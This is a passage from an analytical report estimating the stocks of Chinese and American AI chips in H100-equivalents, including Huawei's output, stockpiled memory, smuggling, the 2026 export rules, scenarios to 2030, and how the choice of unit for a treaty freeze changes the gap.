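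Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, publishes both how many chips it makes and how many it sells. In 2025 it made 127,673 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips that aren't meant for data centers, which leaves roughly 110,000 AI chips sold. IDC counted 116,000, and *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) gives 142,000, almost 30% more than Epoch AI's figure.

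Nobody has published a count of the Chinese chips in use. ChinaTalk doesn't deduct chips that have burned out, and few owners describe their fleets. Horinger has about 113,000 Ascends. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Even if all of these are Ascends, they add up to about a seventh of the 1.25 million in ChinaTalk's count. The rest are presumably spread over many other sites or waiting to be installed.

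### Huawei's output in 2025

Most estimates of Huawei's 2025 output fall between 700,000 and 812,000 chips. The highest is from IDC, reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The table converts estimates to H100e at ChinaTalk's rates when the source gives separate figures for the two chip models.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | H100e |
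|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| IDC | Not given | Not given | 812,000 | Not given |
| US Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 | Not given |

The first two rows are not independent, because Epoch AI relied on SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work, for the number of 910Cs. IDC's total is a better check, although it may include other Ascend models.

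The mix of chip models matters more than the total number of chips. The investment firm Bernstein counts only 13% fewer chips than Patel and colleagues, but its count represents 30% less computing power because it includes fewer 910Cs, and a 910C has more computing power than two 910Bs.

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips is far below the others. Epoch AI suggests that this figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. If so, the department and the private analysts could both be right about Huawei's output and disagree only about which chips count as Chinese.

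### The inventory by maker

ChinaTalk's inventory covers Huawei and nine smaller companies:

| Maker | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 499,000 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 201,800 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 0.15 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 0.26 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 0.17 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 0.13 | 25,800 |
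| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 0.19 | 36,700 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | 0.37 | 904,400 |

Huawei made about half of these chips, but they account for more than three-quarters of the computing power, so an error in the number of Huawei's 910Cs changes the total much more than an error in a smaller maker's count. ChinaTalk's figure for Cambricon in 2024 and 2025 is about 35,000 chips higher than Epoch AI's, a difference of only 9,000 H100e. If ChinaTalk has overestimated the number of 910Cs by 10%, the total is 50,000 H100e too high. Some figures for the smallest makers stop in mid-2025, but their chips are so weak that later sales would add little.

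The 90% interval is wide, from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, mainly because the conversion rates are uncertain. Published ratings for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, depending on the variant. Huawei hasn't published an 8-bit rating for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. That is reasonable, since DeepSeek has run its models on 910Cs in an 8-bit integer format. But if the 910C ran no faster at 8 bits, it would count as only 0.40 H100e, and ChinaTalk's total would fall to about 670,000.

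Even chips with the same name can have different ratings. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) found many variants of the newer Ascend 950, with different numbers of processing cores and amounts of memory. Only some of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so the company pairs weaker dies with weaker memory and sells them as separate versions. An inspector would need to know each chip's exact version to calculate its H100e.

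IDC counts cards, the circuit boards that carry the chips, and treats every card alike. By IDC's count, Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million cards in China in 2025, or 41% of the roughly 4 million shipped there. Huawei shipped 812,000 of the 1.65 million, about half, followed by T-Head with 265,000 and Kunlunxin and Cambricon with 116,000 each. At the conversion rates above, the 1.65 million cards come to about 680,000 H100e, the computing power of roughly 270,000 Nvidia B200s.

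IDC also seems to define AI chips more broadly than Epoch AI or ChinaTalk does. It counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025. Epoch AI's figures suggest that about 400,000 H20s were sold legally that year and 280,000 chips were smuggled, which together is less than a third of IDC's count. Late deliveries could explain some of the difference, but IDC probably also includes weaker Nvidia cards. IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it had counted when it put Nvidia's share at 34% and Huawei's at 28% for the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Negotiators would need that information to convert the shares into computing power.

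### What makes a chip domestic

Many of Huawei's chips are Chinese in design but contain foreign parts. The research firm TechInsights took apart several 910C chips and found dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025)).

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought them in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, for roughly $500 million. These dies would have been enough for all the Ascends that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, and Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million if one chip in five failed during packaging. Huawei also used some dies from SMIC, China's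 largest chip manufacturer, but no public source gives the split.

Nearly all the memory was probably foreign as well. China had bought 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung delivered 7 million of those in December 2024, in the few weeks between the announcement of US controls on HBM and the deadline for full compliance. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, still produced very little HBM at the end of 2025.

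In a count by territory, a finished 910C in Shanghai adds 0.77 H100e to China's stock wherever its parts came from. The origin would matter if negotiators refused to count illegally obtained hardware toward China's baseline. They would then have to decide whether to treat a Chinese chip with a TSMC die like a smuggled chip. Excluding every such chip could remove most of Huawei's 700,000 H100e from the baseline, even though the chips would still work.

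### Dies and memory in storage

Huawei also holds parts it hasn't yet assembled into chips. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they thought many would go unused because Huawei lacked the memory for them. The size of this surplus is uncertain. In the same article, they write that unlimited memory would have raised Huawei's 2025 output only to 1,175,000 chips, 370,000 more than they projected.

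Since memory is the scarcer part, it gives a better idea of how many chips Huawei could still finish. Epoch AI estimates the stockpile at the end of 2025 as follows:

1. About 80% of the 13 million foreign stacks went to Huawei, or 10.4 million.
2. From late 2024 through 2025, Huawei made roughly 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks.
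3. If 20% of chips fail during packaging, Huawei used about 7.6 million stacks to make them.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same losses.
5. Memory smuggled into China during 2025 probably replaced some of the stockpile that Huawei would otherwise have used. This raises the estimate to 430,000 chips.

The last step, inferring the amount of smuggled memory from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, is the weakest. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

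At 0.77 H100e each, 430,000 910Cs would add about 330,000 H100e, more than a third of ChinaTalk's inventory of Chinese-made chips. A baseline for the end of 2025 that counted only finished chips would omit these 910Cs, although Huawei could probably have assembled most of them within months.

Counting dies and memory as if they were finished chips would overstate the total, because some parts would fail during packaging and dies without memory can't run a model. A fair count would include only complete sets of dies and memory. Counting parts by territory would also affect the United States and China unequally, because most of Nvidia's parts are made and packaged in Taiwan and South Korea.

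A treaty could instead require both governments to declare their unassembled parts without adding them to the baseline. Any chip made from these parts would count toward the cap once finished. China would probably object under a proportional freeze, because it would get no credit for parts it had already bought and would have no room under the cap to use them. But if the parts stayed undeclared, inspectors would have trouble noticing that Huawei was turning them into chips.

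### Rated and delivered performance

Huawei's chips may do much less in practice than their H100e ratings suggest, partly because of their software. Developers have spent years refining CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI considers Huawei's equivalent, CANN, far less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

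Meituan, by contrast, announced in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips (The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*). According to the model's documentation (Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*), the company trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens and never had to go back to an earlier saved version after a failure.

Meituan didn't name the chip. Cunningham thinks it was probably the Ascend 910B or something similar, because Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out the 910C. The amount of computation follows from a standard approximation, which multiplies the tokens by six times the number of parameters (the model's internal values) active for each token:

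6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

That is ten times the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, yet 50,000 910Bs count as only about 17,000 H100e.

The run shows that Chinese chips can train a large model, but not how efficiently. Cunningham assumes that the chips achieved 30% of their rated speed, the figure Huawei reported for a training run of its own on about 6,000 Ascends. With an allowance for interruptions, this gives about 1.7 million chip-days, or just over a month on 50,000 chips. Meituan says only that the run took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means at least 2 million, the run was less efficient than in Cunningham's main estimate.

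For training, the shortfall compared with Nvidia could be large. In Cunningham's model, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, delivers as much training performance as eight to ten 910Cs. Measured in H100e, a chip of that generation equals only a little over three 910Cs. On Cunningham's ratio, China's 650,000 910Cs would provide as much training capacity as 160,000 to 200,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, compared with 499,000 on paper. Cunningham's ratio comes from modelling rather than side-by-side tests.

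For inference, H100e may understate what Huawei's newest chips can do. A GB300 has about five times the arithmetic speed of an Ascend 950DT, but Cunningham estimates that it serves only about three times as many tokens, because inference depends more on memory bandwidth.

DeepSeek's recent use of Huawei chips also suggests that they work well for inference. The company says Ascend 950s now handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Over a two-hour period, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each stream then produced about 138 tokens per second. The wait was shorter because the system had cached most of the input and could reuse earlier calculations. DeepSeek's figures don't include the number of chips needed for this traffic, so they can't be used to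 measure efficiency.

Shan and Patel describe Huawei's software ecosystem as "already mature", which contradicts Epoch AI's assessment. They may disagree partly because they have different kinds of work in mind. Shan and Patel's evidence is mostly tests of a 950 and the code DeepSeek released for running its models on Ascends, whereas Epoch AI's main example is a failed training run. Even Shan and Patel don't expect DeepSeek to rely primarily on Huawei until 2027 or 2028. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, likewise distinguishes China's growing share of chip sales from Nvidia's continued lead in training.

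American negotiators could agree to discount Ascend chips for their poor software, which would lower China's baseline. But the discount would soon be out of date, since better software could raise the output of existing chips.

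## Where the gap is projected to go

On current forecasts, the absolute gap between American and Chinese computing power will probably keep growing until at least 2030, but the ratio could rise or fall. A proportional freeze would preserve the ratio, while the cuts needed to reach a common ceiling would depend on how much computing power each country has.

At the end of 2025 the United States had about 15 million H100e and China about 2 million, if Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right. The ratio was 7.5 to 1 and the difference was 13 million. If the United States then added 15 million and China 4 million, the ratio would fall to 5 to 1 (30 million to 6 million), while the difference would rise to 24 million. From this starting point, China narrows the ratio if it adds more than about 13% of what the United States adds, but it narrows the difference only if it adds more than the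 United States does.

### Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei

In a forecast updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100e in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% if Huawei's were at the top of its confidence interval and Nvidia's at the bottom.

The forecast starts from memory, because a shortage of HBM limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Epoch AI's researchers matched each source of memory to the Ascend model that can use it. The H100e figures below multiply their chip counts by each model's rating:

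| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 331,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 871,000 |

Huawei makes almost twice as many chips as in 2025, but their combined computing power grows by only about two-thirds. An Ascend 950 has about two-thirds of the 910C's arithmetic speed because Huawei shrank each of its two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, which matters more now that Huawei depends on SMIC instead of TSMC.

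Chinese HBM accounts for only about 120,000 of these H100e. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026, so for later years it calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

1. **Memory supply.** By SemiAnalysis's estimate, CXMT was using 5,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month for HBM in late 2025 and will raise this to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 the next year and 100,000 the year after. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. It gives Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028, and all the output of XMC, a smaller company that makes a tenth as much.
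2. **Chips per unit of memory.** After subtracting defective memory, Epoch AI divides what is left by the amount each chip needs, such as 96 gigabytes for the 950DT. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028.
3. **Performance per chip.** Nvidia gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte in 2026 and about 9 times as much in 2028, because its chips improve faster.

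Multiplying the last two steps gives a gap of about 200 to 1 in 2026 (73 × 2.7) and 100 to 1 in 2028 (11 × 9). In 2028 Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million H100e and Huawei just under 1 million, about 1% of Nvidia's total. Nvidia hasn't settled the specifications of its main chip for 2028, but even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's.

Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each generation through the Ascend 970 in late 2028. It can't get much of that gain from smaller transistors. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half as many as TSMC fits with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips, and SMIC's next process should add only about 20%. Huawei therefore has to use larger dies or put more of them in each package, and both raise the risk of a defect. The 970 would be the first Ascend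 to come close to Nvidia's B200, four years after the B200 appeared.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is much rougher. It assumes that Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications, and that each one is eight times as fast as a 950. The result is 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12–18% of what Nvidia would produce in 2028. Some published estimates of memory wafer starts are nearer 1.4 million a month, which would lower the result to about 8 to 13 million H100e.

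The 12 to 18 million H100e would require 3 to 4.5 million very large chips. SMIC might run out of capacity to make the dies before Huawei ran out of memory.

### The case for faster Chinese growth

Forecasts of Huawei's output have been too low before. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire called 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI and IDC now put the number at about 800,000. For 2026, McGuire considered a median case of 1 million chips and an aggressive case of 2 million. Epoch AI's figure is 1.5 million, halfway between the two.

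Huawei made most of its 2025 chips with stockpiled foreign parts, which should be gone by 2027. An analyst who underestimated the stockpile would therefore have been wrong about 2025 but not necessarily about 2027. Even in McGuire's aggressive case, in which Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027, it would produce only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia.

SemiAnalysis's estimates of factory capacity give a better reason to expect fast growth. They show CXMT's HBM production growing twentyfold in three years, or about 2.7-fold a year, slightly faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI finds in the computing power added worldwide each year. Huawei also seems to have had more dies than it could use. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of memory. However, Patel and colleagues,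 also at SemiAnalysis, projected far more finished chips.

Epoch AI's figure of 1% for 2028 also leaves out chips without HBM, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. If Huawei made another 750,000 of them in 2028, with twice the performance of today's, they would add about 760,000 H100e and bring its output to almost 1.8 million, still under 2% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI left them out because Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include more such chips, though a severe memory shortage could change those plans.

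China's official totals suggest faster growth than the Huawei forecast does. The industry ministry's total grew about 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026, nearly as fast as world capacity, which grew 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The National Data Administration's total rose by the equivalent of 860,000 H100s in the first seven months of 2026, almost as much as Huawei is expected to produce in the whole year. Smuggled chips and smaller Chinese makers could explain much of the growth that Huawei's chips don't, unless officials have again widened what they count.

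For the years after 2030, Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. China can still import most of the equipment for joining two layers. Huawei is starting with phone chips because their small dies are easier to make without defects. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone dies work, only 12% of dies the size of a large AI chip would work at the same defect density. With two layers, about half of the phone chips would work, but only about 1% of the large ones. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in its Ascend AI chips until 2030, so the technique can hardly affect China's stock before then.

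### Imports and the 2026 export rules

Imports could change China's total much faster than new factories. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began reviewing license applications case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so a million H200s would add a million H100e, more than Huawei's output for 2026.

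McGuire calculated that a larger export allowance of three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The chips would equal 3.4 times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split them equally, each would get 750,000, half the capacity of Colossus 2 today.

Washington approved sales of up to 100,000 H200 chips to each of ten Chinese companies, or up to a million in total (James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), but far fewer have arrived. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first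 deliveries in August, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

According to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each by November, but about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia said that month that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but had stopped shipping them. It didn't explain the halt and left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

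The two figures can't describe the same chips. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 a chip, far below any plausible price for an H200. Perhaps Nvidia hasn't yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales.

Beijing's motives affect how long its limits on chip imports will last. When China blocked imports of the weaker H20, McGuire thought it was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. China has since restricted the H200, which suggests it also wants to protect its own chipmakers. If Beijing lifted the limits, the chips in Hong Kong could cross the border within weeks and add 600,000 H100e to the mainland's stock, almost a third of what China had at the end of 2025. US export law already treats Hong Kong as part of China, so treaty negotiators might count those chips as China's before they moved.

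The Commerce Department's interim rule of November 19, 2026 affects other routes into China. Besides restricting remote access, it makes these changes, according to Morrison Foerster:

- Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. Sales to companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them.
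- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer isn't a restricted AI chip. Huawei got its TSMC dies by ordering through another company, so this could make a repeat harder.
- The rule formally repeals most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had never enforced.

None of the main changes Morrison Foerster lists alters the January policy on H200s. The department is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise the terms.

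A rough total for China's additions in 2026 combines production, smuggling and legal imports:

| Channel | H100e added in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 880,000 | Epoch AI's median |
| Other Chinese makers | 220,000 | Assumes Huawei makes 80% of Chinese AI computing power, as Epoch AI does |
| Smuggled chips | 650,000 | $11 billion of suspicious trade, at 2025 prices |
| Licensed H200s on the mainland | 40,000 | Grunewald's estimate |
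| Total | 1,790,000 | |

The smuggling figure is the least certain and makes up more than a third of the total, so even the current year's additions can't be known precisely. Rented chips are excluded because they aren't in China.

### What could slow the United States

Nvidia's output has to be converted before it can serve as a forecast of the American stock. Some of its chips go to other countries, and Google and Amazon design their own. In the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia shipped 65.5% of the computing power from the five largest chip designers, according to Voronoi, a data graphics site. If that share holds and 75% of new capacity goes to the United States, the calculation for 2026 is:

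23 million ÷ 0.655 × 0.75 ≈ 26.3 million H100e

The same formula gives 114.5 million for 2028 if Nvidia's output that year is 100 million. For 2027, it gives about 55 million, assuming steady growth between the two years. The 2026 estimate puts the world stock at about 55 million H100e by the end of the year, close to the 52 million that Epoch AI's 2.6-fold growth rate would give.

This growth would be very expensive. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Dividing that by the 35 million H100e added worldwide in 2026 gives roughly $28,500 per H100e, including buildings and power equipment. At that price, the 153 million H100e in the 2028 forecast would cost about $4.4 trillion. Newer chips provide more computing per dollar, but the cost per H100e would have to fall by more than three-quarters for spending to stay at $1 trillion. Companies may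 find it harder to raise much more than that after the fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026.

Electricity may be less of a constraint than it appears from the chip numbers, because each generation of chips does more with the same power. At Colossus 2's 0.85 kW per H100e, the American additions would need 22 GW in 2026 and 97 GW in 2028. But the record for computing power at a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, or about 2.3-fold a year. If efficiency keeps improving at the rate implied by these trends, the 2028 additions would need about 47 GW, roughly twice as much as in 2026. If Nvidia's Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation, as Nvidia claims, the 2028 additions would need only 18 GW, slightly less than in 2026.

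Local opposition can stop a large site, but one site makes little difference to the national total. Meta's Hyperion is the largest site projected for January 2028, with 3.7 million H100e. The forecast puts the American stock at about 96 million by then, so canceling Hyperion would reduce it by about 4%. Opposition would slow the country as a whole only if many states or utilities refused new data centers. Local opposition would have more effect on a baseline that counted only each country's largest site.

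An interruption in chip deliveries from Taiwan would do the most damage, because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips there. If deliveries stopped for all of 2028, the American stock would stay at about 96 million H100e instead of reaching 211 million. China would also stop receiving smuggled and licensed Nvidia chips, but it could keep making its own.

Epoch AI estimates that, across the whole economy, China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply. For AI chips alone, the United States has more to lose, since almost all of its new capacity comes through Taiwan.

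### Three scenarios to 2030

The scenarios below count the chips located in each country, including smuggled ones but not capacity rented abroad. They start with 15 million H100e in the United States and 2 million in China at the end of 2025, and they don't subtract chips that wear out. All three use the same additions for 2026, because the year is almost over.

Under **tight controls**, China adds only chips made with Chinese HBM from 2027. Huawei produces 0.35 million H100e in 2027 and 1 million in 2028. By 2030, HBM capacity is ten times its end-2026 level, which Epoch AI considers reasonable for CXMT, and Huawei produces 8.3 million H100e. Other Chinese makers add a quarter as much as Huawei each year. US annual additions follow the Nvidia forecast through 2028 and then stop growing.

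The **open imports** scenario is the same, except that China also imports 3 million H200s or equivalent chips in 2027 and 4.5 million in each later year. These are the amounts McGuire considered, shifted one year later.

In the **American slowdown, Chinese surge** scenario, China imports as many chips as in the open-imports scenario, and Huawei reaches 15 million H100e in 2030, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range. The United States keeps adding computing power at its 2026 rate.

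Annual additions are shown below in millions of H100e. The Chinese figures for 2029 are based on an assumed constant growth rate in domestic production between 2028 and 2030.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Nvidia forecast | 26.3 | 55.0 | 114.5 | 114.5 | 114.5 |
| United States, slowdown | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| China, tight controls | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
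| China, open imports | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 14.9 |
| China, surge | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 23.3 |

Each stock is the starting amount plus all the additions so far. Under tight controls, for example, China's stock at the end of 2028 is 2.0 + 1.8 + 0.4 + 1.3 = 5.5 million.

| Scenario | End of | United States | China | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2026 | 41.3 | 3.8 | 11 to 1 | 37.5 |
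| Tight controls | 2028 | 210.8 | 5.5 | 38 to 1 | 205.3 |
| Tight controls | 2030 | 439.8 | 19.5 | 23 to 1 | 420.3 |
| Open imports | 2028 | 210.8 | 13.0 | 16 to 1 | 197.8 |
| Open imports | 2030 | 439.8 | 36.0 | 12 to 1 | 403.8 |
| American slowdown, Chinese surge | 2028 | 93.9 | 13.0 | 7 to 1 | 80.9 |
| American slowdown, Chinese surge | 2030 | 146.5 | 45.6 | 3 to 1 | 100.9 |

The projected ratio of 11 to 1 for the end of 2026 fits other evidence fairly well. Moving ChinaTalk's million rented H100e from the American total to China's gives about 8 to 1, which matches the Institute for Progress's projection when computing power is counted by who uses it. China's official totals suggest only about 3 million H100e at the end of the year, so the estimate of 3.8 million may be too high.

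Opening imports more than doubles China's stock in 2028 and cuts the US-to-China ratio from 38 to 1 to 16 to 1, but the absolute difference shrinks by less than 4%. Under tight controls, the ratio falls after 2028 as Chinese memory production grows, but the difference doubles. Even with an American slowdown and a Chinese surge, the United States still adds slightly more than China in 2030. If Huawei reached 18 million H100e, the top of Epoch AI's range, China would add about 27 million that year and the difference would start to shrink.

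China will probably do better by 2028 than in the tight-controls scenario, which assumes that smuggling stops and that Huawei stops making chips without HBM. If smuggling and production of those chips continued at their 2026 levels, they would add about 2 million H100e over two years and lower the ratio to about 28 to 1. The 2030 figures are much less certain. If American additions kept doubling after 2028 instead of leveling off, the US stock would reach about 900 million H100e, twice the figure in the table.

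## How the choice of unit changes the gap

The forecasts above count peak operations, in H100e. Negotiators could instead count chips, memory bandwidth, electric power or the amount of work that chips do in a test. The American lead at the end of 2025 was about 7.5 to 1 in peak operations, but only about 3 or 4 to 1 in three of the alternatives:

| Unit | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
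| Number of chips | 13 million | 4.9 million | 2.7 to 1 |
| Peak operations | 15 million H100e | 2.0 million H100e | 7.5 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth | Equal to 15 million H100s | Equal to 3.9 million H100s | 3.9 to 1 |
| Electric power | 18 GW | 4.2 GW | 4.3 to 1 |

Only the second row comes fairly directly from published estimates. The others are rough conversions, which the following sections explain.

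On the day a freeze begins, each country keeps the chips it has, whatever unit the limit is measured in. The unit starts to matter when companies replace old chips, because a new chip may use up more or less of the limit than the chip it replaces.

### Number of chips

Chips are the easiest unit to count, because inspectors can check serial numbers without knowing how fast each chip is. The treaty would still have to define a chip. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia announced its Rubin system in 2025 as the NVL144, after its number of dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, after its number of packages. Depending on the definition, the same system could count as 72 or 144 chips toward a country's limit.

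China looks strongest when the unit is the number of chips, because it has many weak ones. 何 reports that, in Epoch AI's customs-based data, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power. If countries other than the United States and China hold 18% of the chips, matching their share of computing power, the United States has 64%. Its lead is then 3.6 to 1 in chips, compared with 7.2 to 1 in computing power.

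The first table's ratio of 2.7 to 1 is lower because its Chinese total adds up every category in the earlier estimates, including 1.2 million chips from makers smaller than Huawei. The American figure is 64% of the 20 million chips that the leading designers had shipped worldwide.

The difference is larger for new production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Nvidia's chips average 3.9 H100e each and Huawei's 0.6, so Huawei's chips would provide about a twenty-fifth as much computing power in total.

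A freeze on chip numbers favors whichever country can get better chips, since upgrades don't count against the limit. Upgrades can raise computing power quickly. Epoch AI finds that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs to Google rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. The average TPU shipped therefore became about a fifth more powerful in three months.

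### Peak operations

To check a limit on operations, inspectors would multiply the number of chips of each exact version by that version's rated speed and perhaps run a short arithmetic test on a sample.

The ratio also depends on the number format. Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, 6.75 times as many as Huawei's Ascend 950. At 8 bits, the B300 is only about 5 times as fast (2.5 H100e against 0.5). A treaty that counted 4-bit operations would therefore give the United States a larger baseline for its newest chips, but those chips would also use up more of any common limit.

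Under a freeze on operations, a company that installs one B300 has to retire chips totaling 2.5 H100e, so neither country can increase its arithmetic capacity by upgrading. But either can still get chips with more memory. The H200 counts as one H100e, like the H100, but has six stacks of newer memory instead of five, which makes it better at inference, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

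### Memory bandwidth and the H20

When a model generates text, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each new token. The chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating, so memory bandwidth can be a better guide to inference capacity than arithmetic speed.

The H20 is the hardest chip to express in H100e because it combines slow arithmetic with fast memory. Nvidia rates its memory bandwidth at 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s) and the H100's at 3.35 TB/s. The 1.5 million H20s in ChinaTalk's count therefore have as much bandwidth as about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their total in H100e.

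A treaty limit on operations would encourage companies to design more chips like the H20. A country allowed one million H100e could install one million H100s or 6.7 million H20s, and the H20s would have eight times the total memory bandwidth. Fully exploiting this loophole would be expensive, since that many H20s would cost about $80 billion at $12,000 each.

The H20 also accounts for most of the difference between China's totals in the two units. The table below converts the Chinese stock at the end of 2025, using Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling:

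| Chips in China | H100e (millions) | Bandwidth, as a number of H100s (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.22 | 1.79 |
| A100, A800 and H800 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Huawei | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Smuggled | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Smaller Chinese makers | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 2.00 | 3.87 |

The Huawei row uses 3.2 TB/s for the 910C and half that for the 910B, which has half as many memory stacks. The calculation assumes the same bandwidth per operation as an H100 for the last two categories and for the United States. The US assumption is reasonable for Nvidia's recent chips, because a B200 has about 2.5 times an H100's arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its bandwidth. It is less certain for Google's and Amazon's chips.

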